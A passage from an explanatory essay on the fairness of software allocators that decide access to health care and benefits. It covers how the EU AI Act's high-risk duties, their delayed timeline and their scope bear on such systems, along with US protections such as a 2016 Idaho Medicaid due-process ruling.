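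One worry is that a fair process can produce an unjust result and make it look respectable. Daniels and Sabin reply that the process must respect wider requirements of justice. In an allocator, these can be constraints that the committee has no power to remove. If a majority voted to count a year of a disabled person's life as worth less, the software would have to reject that weight. The committee can't set these limits for itself, so they have to come from law.

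### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed law on the subject. Its AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as health care. As passed in 2024, the act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

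Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to begin. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new starting date for this group of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the date by which the main parts of the act should all apply:

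| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The last main parts of the act apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A public authority that already uses an allocator when the duties begin has until August 2030 to comply, as long as the allocator's design does not change significantly. A badly designed score could therefore keep ranking people for years, and its operator would have a reason not to redesign it.

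The act may not cover some allocators at all, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A formula like the US lung score, with weights chosen by a committee, might fall outside the act if it were used in Europe, even though it can determine who lives just as a neural network can.

The United States has no equivalent general law, but existing protections apply whatever the technology. For example, the 2024 federal rule against discounting the value of extending disabled people's lives applies whether a committee or a computer does the discounting. Courts can also intervene, as in 2016, when a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula for setting the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was so arbitrary that it violated their right to due process.
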